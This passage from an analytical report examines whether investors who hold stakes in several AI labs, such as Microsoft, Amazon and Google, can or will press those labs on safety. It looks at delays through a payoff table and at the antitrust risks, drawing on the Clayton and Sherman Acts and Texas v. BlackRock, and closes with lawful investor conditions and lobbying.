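The cases rule out the simplest version of the dilution view, in which investors who back one lab demand safety and those who back several don't. Microsoft had bet almost entirely on OpenAI in 2023, yet it helped defeat the board that was trying to supervise Altman. Amazon had stakes in both leading labs in 2026 and still warned officials about Claude. Backing several labs could still make investors somewhat less likely to demand safety.

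Three cases are only weak evidence about whether hedging makes investors less likely to press for safety, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose that under the dilution view, an unhedged investor presses for safety in 50 percent of disputes and a hedged one in 20 percent, and that if hedging makes no difference, both do so in 35 percent. Microsoft didn't press for safety in November 2023, Amazon didn't in March 2026, and Amazon did in June 2026. The chance of that pattern is 8 percent under the dilution view and about 15 percent if hedging makes no difference. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that hedging makes no difference at about 65 percent.

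That conclusion is fragile. The figure falls to 56 percent if the Deployment Safety Board counts as a fourth case, one in which an unhedged investor did ask for safety. Whether it should count is debatable, given what Microsoft did in India. The calculation also treats Amazon's two decisions as independent, although the same executives made both within a few months.

The known cases are probably not typical either. Outsiders can read Nadella's messages only because Musk sued, and they know about Jassy's conversations only because people leaked them. An investor that privately persuaded a lab to test a model for another month, or pressed it to release one early, would leave no public trace.

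Continued funding is also hard to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had fallen short in safety tests, and in October it fired three safety researchers. Investors sent it $11 billion on November 6. They evidently didn't see either event as a reason to withhold the money. But some may have asked for explanations first, and some may have been reassured that OpenAI had held back a flawed model.

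Nobody can observe the same investor in the same dispute both with and without a stake in a rival. Comparing Microsoft before and after 2023 is a poor substitute, because OpenAI also became far larger and less dependent on Microsoft over that period. It would be better to compare two similar venture firms in one dispute. In March 2026, ICONIQ, which owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Anthropic to find a solution with the Pentagon. If Menlo Ventures, which had no OpenAI shares, privately gave the same advice, ICONIQ's stake in OpenAI probably made little difference to what it advised. If Menlo told Anthropic to keep its position, that would be some of the first direct evidence for the dilution view.

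## Whether investors may press several labs at once

A lab that delays alone loses business to its rivals. Investors who own small parts of several labs could in theory prevent most of that loss by asking every lab for the same delay. In an invented example with two labs, a three-month delay costs a lab $1 billion in postponed sales and saves it $3 billion in expected losses from accidents. If only one lab delays, it also loses $10 billion of business to the other.

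| | Rival delays | Rival doesn't delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab delays | Gains $2 billion | Loses $8 billion |
| Lab doesn't delay | Gains $10 billion | No change |

Both labs do better if they both delay than if neither does. But each is $8 billion better off not delaying, whatever the other does, so asking both to delay won't be enough. The investors would need a penalty worth more than $8 billion to each lab, or a way to detect a broken promise before the lab had gained much from it.

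Investors would also need to reach nearly every serious competitor. If a third lab carried on and took $4 billion of business from each of the two that delayed, each would lose $2 billion and would have done better to refuse. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic can't make Google join in, because its founders control its parent company and Gemini doesn't depend on outside money.

Other requests depend less on what rivals do. A lab can publish its test results without losing many customers, even if no other lab does. Investors most need to press several labs at once when they ask for a delay, but that request is also the most likely to break competition law.

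### The rules on owning competitors

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law from 1914, forbids share purchases whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition." It exempts investors who buy shares "solely for investment" and don't use them, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition. An investor can break the law without controlling the company, and can lose the exemption long after the purchase. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23 percent stake in General Motors that it had bought decades earlier.

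A venture firm that owns 1 percent of two labs and leaves them alone should qualify for the exemption. Amazon and Google would find it harder to argue that they invested solely for the return, because they also supply Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it. Holding shares without votes gives them fewer ways to use the stock to reduce competition, but the words "or otherwise" mean that uses besides voting also count.

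Section 8 of the same act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, unless their competing sales are very small. US authorities also apply it to investment firms that send a different partner to each board. A venture firm therefore can't safely put one partner on OpenAI's board and another on Anthropic's, even if both would only ask about testing there. It can, however, have a director at one lab and own shares in the other.

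When several investors act together, they must also consider section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as automatically illegal, such as competitors agreeing to produce less. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," examining the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

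Preventing harm to the public doesn't count as a benefit to competition. A professional society banned engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978. Investors who organized a delay would probably have to show that the delay gave customers a better product or strengthened competition.

### Texas v. BlackRock

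The most important test of these rules is a lawsuit over coal. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, and two more states joined later. All three own shares in nine competing American coal companies, and together they hold 25 to 34 percent of seven of them. The states claim that the managers used these shares to make the companies mine less coal, raising prices for consumers and profits for shareholders.

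The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the case proceed in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), which sets out the alleged evidence. The managers joined climate initiatives whose goals implied less coal, and repeated those goals in public. BlackRock and Vanguard joined one of the initiatives on the same day. BlackRock and State Street then voted against coal company directors over poor climate disclosure, and Vanguard met with the coal companies' managers.

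Between 2019 and 2022, the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5 percent, while the companies in the lawsuit cut their output of it by 19.2 percent. In the southern Powder River Basin, a large coal field, privately held companies raised output by 6.1 percent over the same years. The fund managers answer that the pandemic distorts any comparison with 2019, that output rose between 2020 and 2022, and that American coal has been declining for decades.

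Judge Jeremy Kernodle had to assume that the states' factual claims were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the managers did anything wrong. He called the evidence of an agreement among them "a close call." He knew of no earlier court that had decided whether owning shares in competitors could violate section 7. SIFMA (2025), a trade group for securities firms, had argued that it would be unprecedented to hold an investor liable just for owning and voting minority stakes in rivals. Kernodle answered that the states were challenging how the managers had used their shares, not common ownership alone.

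The federal government took the states' side. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told the court that the law protects most index investing and most corporate governance advocacy, but not the use of shares in competitors to encourage lower output across a market. According to Mondaq's *The Texas v. BlackRock ESG Case*, this seems to be the first time the two agencies have backed a common-ownership theory in a lawsuit.

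Kernodle declined to condemn the alleged agreement outright, partly because the fund managers were pressing companies outside their own industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft couldn't rely on that distinction, because they build AI models themselves. An agreement among the three to make Anthropic and OpenAI delay model releases would look much more like an ordinary pact between competitors.

Hanawalt and Fitch (2026) criticize the states' case in *Guilt by (Climate) Association*, but another of their points counts against AI investors. Scholars who want stricter rules for common owners have usually had concentrated markets in mind, and Hanawalt and Fitch say thermal coal isn't one. Frontier AI fits the theory better because it has only a handful of leading labs.

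Vanguard settled in February 2026, denying that it broke the law but agreeing to pay $29.5 million and accept five years of "passivity commitments," according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. Vanguard may not urge a company to take any particular step to reduce carbon emissions. It also may not sell shares, or threaten to, to get a company to do something. Hanawalt and Fitch add that it promised not to nominate directors. Vanguard has therefore given up most of what economists call exit, and much of its voice, at all the American companies its funds own.

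BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* reports that in March 2026 they asked the judge to remove part of it, arguing that electricity buyers are too distant from the coal market to claim damages. The states opposed the request in April. The two sides have until the end of 2027 to gather evidence, according to Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025), so AI investors can't expect a final answer soon.

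### Three requests to a lab

The coal ruling gives some idea of how a court would treat different safety requests, although no court has considered one from investors in AI labs.

| Request | Cost to a lab that complies alone | Nearest comparison in the ruling | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of safety tests | Small | Demands for climate disclosure | Low, unless the results reveal future releases |
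| Admit outside evaluators | Moderate, since testing takes time | A trade group's optional quality label | Low if a lab can release without approval |
| Delay a release | Large | Alleged pressure to mine less coal | High if investors or labs agree on it |

Publishing test results is the safest of the three. Columbia Law School's article notes that the federal agencies treated conversations about oversight and efforts to influence companies' public reporting as compatible with passive investing. But disclosure can still carry legal risk. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) points out that the judge relied partly on allegations that the managers voted similarly on disclosure.

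The states also claim that the managers wanted emissions forecasts that each coal company could use to work out its rivals' planned production. The AI equivalent would be a release schedule, or the amount of computing power a lab has set aside for its next model. An investor avoids this problem by asking for test results from models already on sale. If it asks for results six months before release, it may reveal to each lab when to expect its competitor's next product.

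A request for outside evaluation resembles a case that Kernodle discusses, in which a trade association let manufacturers put its logo on products that met its standards. An appeals court found no automatic violation, because manufacturers could still sell products without the logo. Investors could probably support a common evaluator if labs could still do business without its approval. They would take a bigger risk if they agreed to refuse money to any lab the evaluator hadn't approved, since a lab that lost its funding could complain of a boycott.

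A delay looks most like restricting output, because customers wait longer for a better product and the labs already selling the best models face less pressure to cut prices in the meantime.

Hanawalt and Fitch offer the beginnings of a defense. They argue that the states confuse coal with the pollution it causes. A company that promises to emit less, they say, hasn't promised to sell less, because it might capture the carbon or pay for reductions elsewhere. Similarly, a lab that reduces the risk of accidents hasn't necessarily restricted its sales. This argument works well for outside evaluation or better protection of model weights, but poorly for a delay, because a lab can comply only by selling the new model later.

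A better defense of delays is that labs keep selling their existing models. If a shortage of chips limits how much AI a lab can sell, the chips that would have run the new model can run the old one, and customers may use as much AI as before. But they would be using a worse product, and courts count lower quality as a harm to competition. Investors would do better to ask that a model meet a stated test standard before release than to ask for a fixed three-month delay, because labs could then compete to meet the standard first.

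The investor's reasons also matter. The federal agencies accept that a shareholder may urge a company to leave one market for a more profitable one. So a fund has a good defense if it tells Anthropic that rushing a release would damage Anthropic. It faces much greater legal risk if it says Anthropic can wait because OpenAI has promised to wait too.

A 1939 Supreme Court case, *Interstate Circuit*, shows why. A Texas cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to set minimum ticket prices for cinemas showing older films. Every letter listed all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that its rivals had received the same demand. Most of them went along, and the Court inferred an agreement without evidence that they had spoken to each other. An investor can remove the disadvantage of complying alone only by assuring each lab that the others will comply, and a court would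 look for that assurance.

### How competition authorities treated the AI stakes

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed several AI partnerships in 2024. It can investigate a deal that is large enough and gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which may come from a minority stake, a board seat or a contract. In May it found that Microsoft's small investment in Mistral gave it no such influence. In September it closed its review of Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small, without deciding how much influence Amazon had. In November it found that Google hadn't gained material influence over Anthropic.

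The authority took longer to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control of it, so there was no new merger to investigate. Microsoft could not vote for OpenAI's directors during that time, so the British test for material influence covers much more than voting rights.

Investors can most easily avoid these investigations by having little say in how the labs are run. If Anthropic gave Google the right to block the release of an unsafe Claude model, for example, a competitor would have a veto over Anthropic's most important commercial decision, and regulators would have a much better reason to investigate. Google would risk a long review, and possibly an order to sell its shares, for a right that mostly benefits other people.

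American merger rules also discourage investors from pressing labs. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, anyone making a large purchase of voting shares must notify the government and wait before completing it. The act exempts purchases of up to 10 percent made solely for investment, which means the buyer doesn't intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. A venture firm that buys voting shares while planning to demand a delay could lose the exemption. Dulani and Warr (2025), in *FTC and DOJ Provide Critical Clarity on Passive Investment Rules*, say that in their statement in the coal case, the FTC and DOJ explicitly confirmed for the first time that investors can talk to companies about governance and still count as passive.

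Competitors generally can't use the 10 percent exemption, but the notification rules don't cover non-voting shares. This gives Amazon and Google a reason to accept Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock.

After a court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized internet search, the US Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including its rival Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would hurt its ability to compete. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal, saying it might have unintended consequences, and instead asked that Google give advance notice of future AI investments.

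A forced sale would be far more disruptive now. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon and Google had a combined paper gain of about $260 billion on Anthropic by the day of its listing. Lina Khan criticized the stakes that week, but she no longer runs the Federal Trade Commission, so her criticism had no legal force. Unlike a safety campaigner, she worries that the cloud companies have too much influence over Anthropic, and an investor with a safety veto would have even more influence.

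### What investors have tried together

Shareholders have brought up AI mostly at the large technology companies, where anyone with enough stock can propose a resolution. In December 2024, about 36 percent of the votes at Microsoft supported a report on the risks of training AI on improperly obtained data. Earlier that year, requests for reports on AI-generated misinformation won about 18 percent at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 17 percent at Meta. None of the AI resolutions at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or Amazon passed in 2025.

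The vote totals at Alphabet and Meta understate outside shareholders' support, because the founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so he could defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported. Even a resolution that passed would usually only advise the board. Shareholders have also used these proposals mainly to request reports about data, misinformation or human rights. A Microsoft shareholder who wanted OpenAI to delay a model would have to persuade Microsoft, which would then have to persuade OpenAI.

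Investors have also made some joint appeals. Since 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social goals, has coordinated dozens of investors who ask technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. Some have since done so, but many of them were also under pressure from customers and governments, and publishing principles costs a company much less than delaying a product.

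Climate campaigns are the nearest precedent for making greater demands. Climate Action 100+, which began in 2017, grew to about 700 investors. They had shareholder votes, and they asked the largest corporate emitters to cut emissions, make their boards responsible for climate risk and disclose more. A safety campaign might ask AI labs for quite similar things.

Some evidence suggests that this sort of pressure works. In a 2021 study of companies around the world, José Azar and three colleagues found that the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street concentrated their private meetings on large, high-emitting companies in which they held big stakes. Where the managers owned more of a company, its carbon emissions tended to be lower afterward, especially in later years, when the managers had publicly committed to act on climate change. The study can't fully rule out that the managers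 owned more of companies that were going to cut emissions anyway.

Climate Action 100+ began to lose its largest members in February 2024, when State Street and JPMorgan's fund business left and BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, the other group in the Texas lawsuit, in 2022, and BlackRock left it in January 2025. Political pressure was at least part of the reason. Texas had barred state agencies from investing in BlackRock, and it lifted the ban after the company stepped back from the climate groups, according to the Texas Tribune's *Texas allows state agency investment in BlackRock* (2025).

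BlackRock and State Street formally withdrew from Climate Action 100+, but that didn't end the states' lawsuit. Claims Journal (2025) quotes the states' complaint that withdrawing "does not change the reality" of the firms' holdings. A fund manager's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer never to join such a group. The Trump administration's hostility to climate campaigns may not extend to AI safety, but an AI coalition would face the same statutes, and probably many of the same state attorneys general.

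### Conditions an investor could lawfully set

An investor that backs two labs can write the same safety condition into both contracts without joining a coalition. Google and Amazon already tie some payments to commercial milestones, and the investor could similarly promise to pay each lab $1 billion once outside evaluators had tested that lab's newest model. If it made the offer alone and didn't tell either lab what the other had agreed to, it would run far less legal risk than a group of investors acting together.

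Suppose a lab turned down the $1 billion and had to sell the same amount of stock to someone else for 5 percent less. Refusing would cost its existing owners about $50 million, so the lab should accept any condition that costs less than that. Giving outside evaluators a few weeks of access might cost less. The delay in the earlier example would cost $8 billion. To make refusing it equally expensive, investors would have to withhold about $160 billion, 1.5 times what Anthropic raised at its listing.

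The condition would also need careful drafting. If the investor pays only when the model passes, the lab has a reason to choose a lenient evaluator. If the investor pays as soon as the tests are complete, the lab can collect the money and ignore the results. The investor could instead choose the evaluator and require the lab to publish the findings, with a delay to protect any details that criminals could use.

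Many investors could adopt the same condition if a neutral body wrote a standard clause. The venture-capital associations that put AI warranties into their model contracts could add a promise of outside evaluation before release. Each fund would decide separately whether to use the clause. Labs would come to expect it from every investor, which would reduce the advantage of taking money from one who didn't ask for it. If the funds agreed never to invest without the clause, their agreement would resemble the alleged coal conspiracy.

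A standard clause could plausibly make outside evaluation normal at OpenAI. It would have less effect at Anthropic, which needs new money less, and none at Google.

Governments can do all this more directly. A law can bind every lab in a country, including those that need no investors, and a lab that obeys it doesn't have to worry about losing customers to a domestic rival that refuses. Legislation would also give some say to people who own no AI shares, whom investors have no duty to protect. These people can still suffer in an AI downturn, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out.

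Regulators can also demand information that few investors could get. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and then ordered Anthropic executives to testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned that the investigation could force it to change the design of its models.

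But the commission was looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and a lab that honestly described a dangerous model might not break the rules against that. Governments can also single out companies they dislike, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it expected disproportionate scrutiny. Conditions set by investors would still be useful where the law is narrow or officials enforce it unevenly.

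Investors in several labs also have one lawful way to ask for a common delay, which is to lobby the government. The Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition, as long as the lobbying is genuine. Funds that own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore campaign jointly for a law requiring every lab to pass outside tests before a release. They would be well placed to do so because they wouldn't much mind which lab the law slowed down more.
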